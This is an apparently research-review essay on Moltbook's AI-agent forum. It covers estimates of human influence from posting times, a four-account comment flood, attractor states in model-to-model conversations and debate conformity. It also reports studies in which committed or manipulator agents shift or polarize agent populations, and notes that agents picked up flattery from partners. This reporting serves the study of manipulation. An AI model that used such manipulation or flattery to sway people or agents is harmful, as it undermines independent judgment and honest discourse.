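Li uses the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. Suppose an account posts six times, with gaps of 4.0, 4.2, 3.8, 4.1 and 3.9 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours. The squared differences from the mean average 0.02, so the standard deviation is √0.02, or about 0.14 hours, and the CoV is about 0.04.

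If a second account's gaps are 0.5, 0.5, 1, 2 and 16 hours, the mean is again 4.0, so both accounts post equally often. But the squared differences average 36.3, so the standard deviation is about 6.0 hours and the CoV is about 1.5.

Li calls accounts with a CoV below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1.0 human-influenced, and leaves the rest undecided. The score uses only posts, because agents often comment in reaction to something, and an account needs at least five posts to qualify. Of the 9,838 accounts that qualified, Li classes 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as undecided.

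The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify, so the "human-influenced" accounts were a little under 10% of the total. The percentages are of accounts, not posts, so they can't show how much of the text people wrote.

### Where the famous themes began

Li also searched for the origins of six themes that had made headlines: consciousness, the lobster-themed religion Crustafarianism, hostility to humans, secret languages, crypto tokens, and agents' habit of writing about "my human". For each theme, Li found the earliest post or comment containing certain keywords, checked the timing of its author's posts, and compared how common the theme was before and after Moltbook's shutdown in early February.

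None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account. Consciousness, Crustafarianism and crypto began with accounts that posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human author was in the undecided range, at 0.88, but Li attributes that theme to people too, because its share of posts fell from 0.43% to 0.06% after the restart. "My human" came from Moltbook itself, whose skill file suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Li found the evidence on secret languages mixed.

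This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six originators. If autonomous accounts are 15.3% of the total, four accounts picked at random would all fall outside that group about half the time. The keywords are also broad, including "awareness" and "existence", and the post Li identifies as the start of the consciousness theme discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. The anti-human keywords, however, seem to have missed the flood of "No more humans" posts on 31 January, which made up about a tenth of all posts up to then.

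A fall after the restart doesn't show whether people were responsible either. The phrase "my human" became almost four times rarer, but Li attributes that to the site's instructions rather than to people. The novelty was also wearing off, and promotional posts were taking up more of the site.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The evidence of manipulation is much stronger for comments. Four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in Li's first collection, or 32.4%. Almost all of their comments with a readable date came on 5 February. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li infers that one operator ran all four accounts. However, their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, which is some evidence against this.

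The 32% applies only to the comments Li collected. Moltbook received 3.86 million comments in the fourteen days to 10 February, and 131,399 is about 3.4% of that. A person evidently decided to flood the site, but nobody typed 131,399 comments by hand, so comments can be human-influenced without being human-written.

### What decays down a reply chain

Li reports that human influence fades quickly as agents reply to one another, halving every 0.58 levels in threads started by irregular posters and every 0.72 levels in threads started by regular ones. The post is level 0, a comment on it is level 1, and a reply to that comment is level 2.

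Li measured the average number of words. In threads from irregular posters, it fell from 119 at level 0 to 65 and then 16. Li fitted a curve that drops steeply at first and flattens towards a floor. A half-life of 0.58 means the curve's height above the floor halves every 0.58 levels, which leaves about 30% of that height after one level. A half-life of 0.72 leaves about 38%.

So the half-lives describe how quickly replies get shorter, and a short reply can still pass on an idea. They don't describe even that very accurately, since the average length in threads from regular posters went from 67 words to 68 before dropping to 38. Only 267 threads reached level 2. Li reads the figures as an "intrinsic forgetting mechanism" in AI dialogue and suggests that manipulation may therefore be self-limiting, but word counts can't support that conclusion.

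### Does irregular timing mean a person?

An agent can post irregularly without human intervention. *Autoreflection* (2026), a reply to Li's argument, lists several causes: another agent mentions it, the site refuses a request and the software tries again, the laptop shuts down, or the operator runs out of paid model use. An agent may also start on schedule and decide not to post, since the checklist that Wilson and colleagues reproduce has a step called "Post (if inspired)".

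If an agent wakes on a perfect timer and posts on a random share *p* of its visits, the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one visit in four has a CoV of 0.87, which Li's method leaves undecided. To get below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three visits in four.

The shutdown creates a more serious problem, because Li describes no step for removing the outage from the gaps between posts. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the outage, ten after it and one of 44 hours in between. Its CoV would be about 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Moltbook's change from four-hour to half-hour visits on 5 February could have a similar effect. An agent that posted on every visit, for two days at the old pace and two at the new one, would score about 1.2.

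Li's figures fit this explanation. In two windows of a few days each that began with or after the restart, 47.9% and then 39.3% of active accounts counted as autonomous, compared with 15.3% over the full fourteen days. Any account looks steadier over a short window, so the outage may explain only part of the difference. Still, the main result depends on the window. In an earlier version of the paper, dated 7 February, Li used a shorter period and a minimum of three posts, and found 26.5% of accounts autonomous and 36.8% human-influenced.

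Li had hoped that other signs would back up the timing measure, and in the earlier version they gave it weak support. Irregular accounts more often had owners with no followers on X, and their posts scored higher for promotion and similar markers. In the later version, neither the content markers nor the owners' profiles were significantly related to timing. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, and the later content markers were cruder, but the timing measure no longer has independent support.

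The shutdown is therefore the main remaining check. Moltbook reset every agent's access key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected accounts under close human direction to come back first. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

I would put little weight on this check. The paper's numbers don't fully agree with one another. The 36.9% seems to be left over from the earlier version, because the share in the current one is 54.8%. Elsewhere Li makes the opposite claim, explaining the high autonomous rate after the restart by saying that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconnection and came back before the human-run ones. The stated start and end of the outage are 68 hours apart, not 44, and the paper counts 101 comments by the four flooding accounts on 2 February, when the site should have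 been offline. Even with consistent numbers, an early return would mainly show that an owner was paying attention. Any account active both before and after the outage also has a long gap in its record, which pushes it towards the "human" label.

Li acknowledges that nobody has a set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted to test the method on. People were certainly involved in a lot of what happened on Moltbook, but 54.8% is not a usable estimate of how much.

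Regular timing is better evidence, because hardly anyone could post on the half-hour, day and night, for a week. *Autoreflection* describes three early agents with posting records that no person could plausibly have kept up, all of which wrote at length about their own workings. Because these three cases were selected, they show that automated accounts produced such posts but not how common this was. As Li notes, an operator can also schedule dictated text, so regular timing proves only that the posting was automatic.

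### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Researchers describe the same events very differently. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, write that agents "spontaneously" developed governance and organized religion within three to five days. Li considers the religion a human performance, partly because its founding post, with its "63 Prophet seats", seems too deliberately absurd for a machine, though LLMs can easily write absurd religious prose. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that "one person's agent" created the religion, which leaves open how much the person contributed. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) averaged over 400 posts a day, which suggests automation, but the researchers say they did not check whether every account was non-human.

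10a Labs describes what agents do on Moltbook as "delegated agency", rather than as either "autonomous" or "human". People write the persona and the rules, and the agent then acts on them in situations its operator never sees. On this view, even a perfectly regular agent is carrying out someone's wishes, but the combined result of many such agents may be beyond any single person's control.

This seems right to me, and it changes what a post can be evidence of:

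| What the operator supplied | What the model supplied | What the post can show |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | Nothing, or light editing | What the operator wanted to publish |
| A topic or position | Arguments and wording | How the model argues for a view it was given |
| A custom persona | Topic, arguments and wording | How the model plays that character |
| Only the default files | Topic, arguments and wording | How the model behaves under OpenClaw's standard instructions |

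Even the last row includes human writing. The default persona file, which Wilson and colleagues reproduce, contains the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and an instruction to have opinions. When an agent posts, unprompted, on Moltbook about what it is becoming, it may be following a line that came with the software.

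## What happens when models talk only to each other

A Moltbook post reflects both the model and what people put into its persona file, instructions and feed. Researchers can remove most of the human influence by letting two models talk with no task and no new information, or by passing a text down a chain of models. Such exchanges often drift towards a theme or style that nobody asked for. If exchanges with many different starting points end up at the same theme or style, researchers call it an attractor.

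### How a slight preference builds up

When two models talk to each other, each reply becomes part of the other model's next prompt, along with everything said so far. If each model tends to answer a little more warmly than the message it received, the conversation gets warmer as it goes on. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, credit this explanation to Scott Alexander and describe it as a possible one, since this drift is still poorly understood.

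An invented example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose warmth is scored from 0 to 1, and each reply closes a tenth of the gap between the last message's score and 0.9. A conversation that starts at 0.5 rises to only 0.54 with the first reply, which hardly any reader would notice, but it reaches 0.88 after 30 replies. One that starts at 0.2 reaches 0.87, so by then the starting point makes almost no difference. In an ordinary chat, a person keeps interrupting this process by changing the subject or asking for something.

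### Paired Claude models

The best-known case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" appeared in all but one. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named this behavior the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

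Those conversations all began in much the same way, so on their own they are limited evidence of an attractor. The automated safety tests are better evidence, because about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns even though the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one.

Anthropic repeated the self-conversations on several generations of Claude for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (2026), again with 200 conversations of 30 turns per model. The newer models drifted too, but they ended up elsewhere:

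| Model | Most common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Cosmic affirmations and symbols (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to finish (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations and in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The drop is partly due to labelling, because the Mythos Preview conversations labelled "uncertainty" were mostly about the model's own experience. The change in how conversations ended is clearer, as Anthropic found no spiritual bliss in any model from the 4.5 generation onwards.

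Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, did find this state in one of those models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of seven models, they ran five 60-message conversations between copies of that model. Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

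The two teams probably counted different things. Anthropic looked for strings of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, whereas Lopez-Sola and colleagues had a model sort the conversations into phases and counted any that reached "spiritual/meditative convergence". Only the second method would count a calm exchange about oneness. The teams also used different opening instructions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor comes from dialogue itself rather than from any particular model, but that is hard to accept when three of their seven models usually didn't reach it.

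The drift did not make the models in this study more dangerous. After a conversation, they responded safely to more of the harmful test requests, and the improvement was larger when the conversation had ended in bliss. But the bliss conversations came mainly from different models than the others, and harmful requests to DeepSeek also succeeded less often after a conversation about arithmetic, so the spiritual content may have had little to do with the improvement.

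Li argued from posting times that people had probably started the talk of consciousness on Moltbook. But in these experiments, Claude Opus 4 raised the subject almost every time even though no person took part, so a post about machine consciousness is weak evidence that somebody told the model to write it.

### Passing a text down a chain

In a transmission chain, each model sees only the text the previous one produced, as in the children's game of telephone. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez, Kovač and colleagues ran 50-step chains with six models, starting from 20 human-written texts. Every step in a chain used the same model and the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

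Software scored every version of the text for four properties. Toxicity was the estimated probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1. Difficulty was roughly the number of years of schooling a reader would need to understand it, and length was the number of characters.

To look for attractors, the team fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial one:

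final = *I* + *s* × initial

The slope, *s*, is the fraction of the starting difference that remains at the end. Suppose texts that start at a positivity of −0.5 end at 0.5, and those that start at 0.5 end at 0.7. The gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.2, so *s* is 0.2 and the intercept, *I*, is 0.6. The attractor's strength is 1 − *s*, or 0.8. Its position is *I*/(1 − *s*), or 0.75, the score that another 50 steps would leave unchanged.

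Toxicity had the strongest attractors, with toxicity scores quickly falling to nearly zero whatever the starting text. Positivity, difficulty and length had significantly weaker ones. On average, GPT-3.5 shortened texts, while GPT-4o mini lengthened them. Attraction was strongest when models were told to continue a text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it.

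A single output poorly predicted what a chain of models would produce. In one comparison, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama3-8B at the first step, but after nine steps Llama's text was much less toxic than Mistral's. Companies mostly test models on single answers, so they could easily pick the wrong one for a system in which models read each other's output.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but this is a weaker finding than it sounds because their definition counts any slope between −1 and 1, even one that leaves most of the original difference in place. The straight line can also mislead because it can give only one value, and positivity in the Llama 3 models settled around two.

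The fall in toxicity is encouraging, but it doesn't show that all destructive content declined. The classifier detects rude language, so a polite scam would score near zero from start to finish. The team also didn't test whether false claims survived the chain.

### When the models differ

Agents on a public forum run on many different models, so they may not drift the way identical copies of one model do. Ko and Geiping tested this with 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, first between copies of one model and then between different models. When they mapped the replies by meaning, copies of the same model tended to end in a region specific to that model, and repeated runs ended there too.

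When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the region where its partner ended up when talking to itself. On average, the two finished 23.6% closer together than they did when each talked to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about 27% of the way towards its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67%. The GPT-4.1 nano figure is less certain because the published pairings include that model only once, with the closely related GPT-4o mini. Models also moved a long way in directions unrelated to their partner's region, so a mixed conversation can't be described simply as an average of how the two models usually behave.

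Models picked up their partners' style. Those paired with Claude Haiku commented more on the conversation itself, and those paired with GPT-4o mini or Qwen 3.5 used more flattery.

Two models that end up sounding alike may still disagree. Ko and Geiping had each model rate its own position on the topic after every turn. When copies of the same model talked without assigned sides, their ratings settled at a level typical of that model and did not grow steadily more extreme. When one model had to argue for a proposal and the other against it, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to soften their positions, while Grok remained strongly supportive throughout.

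Different models might also drift the same way because they started out alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Its main example is the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time", whose answers reportedly fall into just two clusters. If models share such tendencies, replacing one company's model with another's would do little to stop the drift, because the new model would push the conversation in the same direction.

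Models may share habits because companies train them on overlapping text and then adjust them in similar ways. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models from six companies a survey of beliefs about the world, and their answers agreed on about half of the positions. On a separate questionnaire, a version of Llama 3.1 70B without the later adjustment scored close to people on whether the world is good, safe and alive. The adjusted version scored lower on all three, near the other companies' models. This comparison suggests that the later training pushes models in a common direction, though one pair of models can't establish the cause.

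The case for a hivemind is weaker than it first appeared. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the metaphors about time and found that they did not form two clusters. The original work had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, and much of the reported similarity was of this kind. Some similarity remained, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, so the models' habits are not fixed.

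### Debate as a way to correct errors

In a debate on a question with a right answer, several models or copies of one model first answer separately. They then read each other's answers and reasons, revise their own over a few rounds, and usually vote. In 2024, Du, Li and colleagues reported that debate improved factual accuracy and reasoning. Many developers took up the idea.

Later work has qualified that claim. According to the account of earlier research in *POIROT* (2026), a paper on tracing failures in groups of agents, a single agent with a strong prompt matched the best discussion methods on most reasoning tasks. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a finding by Choi and colleagues that debate was no more accurate than independent answering when both combined answers in the same way. On this view, much of the early gain came from voting on several answers, which doesn't require discussion.

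Discussion can even make a majority vote less accurate, by making the agents' errors more correlated. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If they are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. By a standard formula, three agents are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2ρ) independent voters, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.5 independent voters.

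*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared a vote on three agents' first answers with a vote after they debated and a vote after each agent reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. The most consistent effect of debate was stronger agreement on wrong answers. In all three models tested, the agents' answers had little independence left by the end of the debate, so a unanimous vote was much weaker evidence that an answer was right than the number of agents suggested.

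In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams of ten copies of a small model debated difficult questions and did worse overall than agents that corrected themselves in isolation. Agents in the teams switched to the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and reading others' reasoning overturned up to 70% of previously correct answers. The teams often voted against a correct answer that at least one agent had given. These percentages are worst cases rather than typical results, and they come from models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026.

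Debates between models can fail for reasons other than conformity. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand and attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, an agent gave the correct answer but the method for choosing the final answer did not select it. The remaining 18 included cases in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus. Making agents more independent would do little to correct one that shares the group's mistake from the start.

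Agents are often right to change an answer after reading others. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) separates peer influence from second thoughts by having five GPT-4o agents reconsider each question on their own, with the others' answers, and with both the others' answers and their reasons. When at least one peer had the correct answer, helpful switches outnumbered harmful ones, after an adjustment for how many peers already supported the agent's first answer. The bleaker results can also hold, because a debate can fix individual mistakes and still make the group's remaining mistakes unanimous.

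### What favours correction and what favours drift

Agents are best placed to correct an error when someone in the exchange already has the right answer or can get it from outside. Running code or looking up a source adds new information, whereas another round of discussion between copies of one model adds only more of what that model already produces. Agents should also commit to an answer before they see anyone else's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others, so showing agents fewer peers is not enough.

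Some obvious remedies are less effective than they seem. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) points out that telling one copy to act as a critic does not by itself stop copies from making the same errors. Giving more weight to confident answers can backfire, according to *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), because a model's confidence is an unreliable sign that it is right. Random variety doesn't solve the problem either, since conformity in the ten-agent teams grew stronger when their first answers were more diverse.

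Drift is most likely when models have no task and have to keep talking. A narrow instruction such as "rephrase this" weakened the attractors in the telephone chains. Letting models end the conversation also helped. When Anthropic gave the copies of Claude Opus 4 that option, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before any spiritual language appeared.

Moltbook has only some of these conditions. Its agents often have no particular task, and few check outside sources. But long exchanges between two agents are rare, and new posts keep arriving from elsewhere. The 30-turn spiral is therefore a poor model of an ordinary Moltbook thread. It fits better when an operator leaves two agents connected overnight.

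## How a view spreads through a population of agents

When two models talk for a long time, each can pull the other towards its own habits, but on a forum a view has to pass between thousands of accounts, most of which never exchange more than one message. In simulations, a small group of agents that never change position can greatly shift the positions of the others, though the size of the shift depends heavily on the set-up. Researchers have found little sign of agents persuading one another on Moltbook, but there is better evidence that messages and instructions can get agents to act.

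### Two formulas for influence

The standard models of spreading opinion are much older than AI agents. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions they hear:

new opinion = *w*₁ × opinion 1 + *w*₂ × opinion 2 + …

The weights add up to 1, and a member may give some weight to its own current opinion. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor, *a*, which is the weight each member keeps on the opinion it started with:

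new opinion = *a* × starting opinion + (1 − *a*) × weighted average of opinions heard

An invented example shows how much the anchor matters. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and all agents give each other equal weight. Nine tenths of the agents start at 0 and follow the formula. The other tenth are a committed minority who always stay at 1. If the ordinary agents hold opinion *x*, the average opinion they hear is 0.1 + 0.9*x*.

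With *a* = 0, the ordinary agents adopt that average, so they move to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1. They pass 0.9 after 22 rounds and approach 1. With *a* = 0.2, they settle where *x* = 0.8(0.1 + 0.9*x*), which is about 0.29.

The effect of the minority's size also depends on the anchor. Without an anchor, even a committed minority of 1% eventually wins, and a larger minority only wins sooner. With an anchor of 0.2, doubling the minority from 10% to 20% of the population raises the final opinion from 0.29 to 0.44.

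An OpenClaw agent's persona file works somewhat like an anchor. The agent receives the file again whenever it runs, so a position written there keeps pulling the agent back. An agent that can edit the file can move its own anchor. If the file doesn't mention a topic, the pull has to come from the model's training. No one has measured *a* for such an agent, so the numbers above are only an illustration.

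Both formulas also assume that influence builds up from round to round, which is unlikely for agents that start every visit in a fresh session.

### Conventions and committed minorities

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested committed minorities with language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Groups of 24 to 200 agents played a naming game. In each round a program paired two agents, and each picked a name from a fixed list without seeing the other's choice. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds and did not know they belonged to a group.

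The groups still settled on a shared name. Some names won more often than others, even when agents tested individually showed no preference for them. The researchers then added agents that always gave a different name. Once there were enough of these agents, the whole group switched to that name, but the number needed varied widely between models.

This is good evidence that a committed minority can overturn a convention. It is weaker evidence about opinions. A name in this game is neither true nor false, and an agent earns points by matching its partner, so switching to a name that others have begun to use is a good strategy.

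In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang et al., 2024), models played people with differing beliefs. The agents tended to converge on the scientifically accurate view, even when their assigned characters began by doubting it. Opinions stayed more divided when agents were instructed to favor information that confirmed their existing beliefs. The models are now several generations old, but the result suggests that when agents discuss facts, their shared model's training also influences their views, which neither formula accounts for.

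### Up to ten agents that never change

In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran discussions among 50 agents, all using Llama 3.2. Opinions ranged from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Ordinary agents started at −1, 0 or 1, while up to ten biased agents stayed at +2 throughout. In each of ten rounds, every agent read the positions and reasons of all the others, and ordinary agents could move by at most one step. The team ran each set-up 15 times and compared the results with the Friedkin–Johnsen formula.

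The table gives the ordinary agents' average movement towards +2.

| Biased agents | Formula | AI safety rules | Vaccine mandates | Stricter immigration rules | Climate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.01 | 1.15 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.49 | 1.89 | 1.91 | 1.92 |

On three of the four topics, the agents moved substantially towards agreement even without biased agents. The biased agents always pushed in that same direction, so part of the movement on those topics comes from the model itself. AI safety, the fourth topic, is the clearest test of the biased agents' influence because the other agents barely moved on their own. On that topic, six biased agents out of 50 shifted the rest by 1.20 points, mostly within the first three rounds.

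Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in language makes a group more open to minority influence than the classical model predicts. That conclusion depends on the strength they chose for the anchor, which ties each agent to its first opinion. They set it at 0.5 in the formula, but the language agents had no equivalent, because their prompts included their previous opinion but not their first. Without an anchor, the same formula gives a movement of about 1.8 after ten rounds with ten biased agents, which is within the range of the Llama results (1.49 to 1.92). The agents may have been easy to move because they had no anchor, rather than because language is especially persuasive.

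The ordinary agents also began to justify their positions in wording closer to that of the biased agents. The team argues that wording converged more than opinion did, so a reader would overestimate how much the agents agreed. That could well happen, but it is hard to establish that wording converged more, because a text-similarity score and a five-point opinion scale have no common unit.

### Manipulators on both sides

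A committed group can also divide a population. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026), in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, measured polarization as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance is 0.25 when half the agents are at −0.5 and half at 0.5, and it rises to 1 if the two halves move to −1 and 1, although the average opinion is still 0.

The agents in this study mainly used GPT-4.1-mini and were connected in networks based on Twitter, Reddit and a mathematical model. At each step, one agent wrote a post and its followers updated their opinions. The researchers turned up to six agents into manipulators by moving each to the extreme it already leaned towards. Some stayed there permanently, while others could still change their opinions.

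Even a few manipulators raised polarization, and permanent manipulators raised it much more than changeable ones. The changeable manipulators often drifted back, and the network ended closer to its usual state. But the permanent manipulators also posted more often, so it is unclear how much of their greater effect came from stubbornness. Spreading manipulators across separate communities did more damage than choosing the best-connected agents as manipulators.

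Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues then tried several countermeasures. Moderators who always argued for the middle reduced polarization, as did moderators who opposed whatever their neighbors believed. The opposing moderators worked better against manipulators, but could make matters worse when there were none, because they brought extreme views into calm communities. The researchers also tried showing agents neutral posts, filtering extreme ones and getting quieter agents to post more. Most of these measures helped, but they generally didn't reduce polarization to its level without manipulators.

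### One source or four at equal exposure

A campaign with many accounts usually also publishes more messages and reaches more readers. To separate these effects, Usman and Williamson (2026) held exposure constant in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*. They registered their plan in advance and ran 448 trials with seven models on four questions about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-written content.

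Each trial had 12 ordinary agents and six rounds. From the second round on, each ordinary agent saw four posts by other ordinary agents and one by an adversary. In some trials, a single account wrote all the adversarial posts. In others, four accounts took turns posting their own versions of the same argument. Either way, the ordinary agents received 60 adversarial posts in total.

Four accounts were no more persuasive than one. On a scale from −3 to 3, the difference was 0.057 in favor of four accounts among the smaller models and 0.040 in favor of one account among the larger ones. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

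The design didn't test the case where the number of accounts would probably matter most, in which an agent sees four apparently independent accounts agree in the same feed. No agent saw more than one adversarial post per round. The result suggests that a claim gains little from appearing under a different name in each post, but it doesn't show that an apparent majority has no effect.

The trials also compared agents that saw a feed of other agents' most-liked posts with agents that saw only the topic. Agents with a feed used slightly more similar words, by about 0.01 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, in both the smaller and the larger models. Minority opinions survived a little less often with a feed among the smaller models, but among the larger ones the decrease was too small to distinguish from chance.

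### How fragile such simulations are

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) object that small design choices can decide a simulation's outcome. They had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The agents' persona described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff. The researchers changed only its layout, from prose to a bulleted list or a table.

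With GPT-5.2, changing only the layout shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by one point. In a second simulation, of a social network, polarization depended on which agents held the best-connected positions and how strongly like-minded agents clustered together.

The objection is stronger against some of the experiments above than others. Berjawi and colleagues used one model and one prompt, and they acknowledge that the prompt may have shaped the results. The manipulation study found the same general pattern with three models, though its strength varied. Usman and Williamson used seven models, and their results show why testing several models is necessary, because the apparent advantage of four accounts reversed between the smaller and larger models.

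Ye and colleagues mainly study simulations that stand in for human society, where sensitivity to layout is a flaw in the experiment. This sensitivity also matters in a forum of real agents. Operators write persona files in many different styles, so two agents with the same stated character may respond differently to the same post.

### Little sign of influence on Moltbook

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for influence in Moltbook's records up to 8 February, which included 1.8 million comments and about 290,000 posts by 38,830 accounts. They used software to compare the meanings of posts, which let them measure whether an agent's later posts had moved closer in meaning to a chosen point of comparison.

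Researchers compared the early and late halves of each agent's record, for agents with at least ten posts. Most had changed only modestly, and the busiest had changed least. The agents did not move in a common direction or towards the site's average.

Next the researchers tested whether agents repeat what earns votes. They took ten of an agent's posts and checked whether its next ten were closer to the best-scoring 30% than to the worst-scoring 30%. When they repeated the calculation with randomly shuffled scores, the results were almost identical.

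In the third test, the team checked whether an agent's own posts became more like a post after the agent commented on it. They compared that post with the agent's posts from before and after the comment, typically 20 of each, and did the same for posts from that day that the agent had not commented on. Again there was no clear difference.

These tests would probably miss some kinds of influence. An account needs around 40 posts in under two weeks to fill both windows in the third test, which favors the most prolific accounts, and these are the most likely to be scripts. Votes may also have carried little information. In the longer record that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected, 53.9% of posts received no upvotes, so the "best" and "worst" posts of many agents may have had nearly the same score. The site records which posts an agent commented on but not which ones it read, so an agent may have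 read the comparison posts and picked up something from them too.

The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one drew recommendations of accounts or posts that existed. The accounts that attracted the most attention changed from day to day. In its first two weeks, then, Moltbook had no well-known leaders who could spread a view.

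### Evidence for rewards and norms

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents, with more than a million posts and three million comments up to 28 February.

One measure of how agents respond to rewards is the share of an agent's posts that came after its most upvoted one. Among the agents with the most karma, Moltbook's running score of approval, this share was about 60%. It fell to about 35% towards the middle of the karma ranking.

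Chance could produce much of this pattern. If the top post falls at a random place in an agent's record, an agent with three posts will have one third of them after it, on average, and an agent with very many posts will have nearly half. Popular agents have a higher share than that, but early posts had a better chance of attention, before the site filled up. An agent's top post would therefore tend to come early, with more posts after it, even if votes had no effect on the agent.

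Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents wrote posts less similar to their public profile description after their most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. But similarity declined during agents' first week anyway, so some fall would be expected even without upvotes. Posts for creating crypto tokens may also have contributed, because they would differ from almost any profile. On 9 February alone there were 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts.

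An agent's public profile is also a poor guide to its anchor. The profile is separate from the persona file that shapes the agent's behavior. Posts were hardly closer to their own author's profile than to a random agent's. Only 5.83% passed a similarity threshold that 5% of random pairings pass.

In 130 of 189 communities with at least 100 posts, an LLM judged that at least one group of similar posts followed a clear convention. This shows that posts within a community repeated a pattern, but not that newcomers learned it as a norm. One account with a template can produce the same repetition, and 30.4% of post titles appeared at least three times. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of communities contained every topic in roughly equal proportions, so any shared conventions probably concerned format more than subject.

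When token posts spread into communities with other purposes, some agents objected. Of 886 distinct posts discussing the spread, 305 were complaints, including some from communities the token posts had not reached. One agent complained that its feed was 90% blocks of code. These complaints were constructive, but they were few compared with the nearly 600,000 token posts, and there is no evidence that they stopped anyone.

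### Do the two studies conflict?

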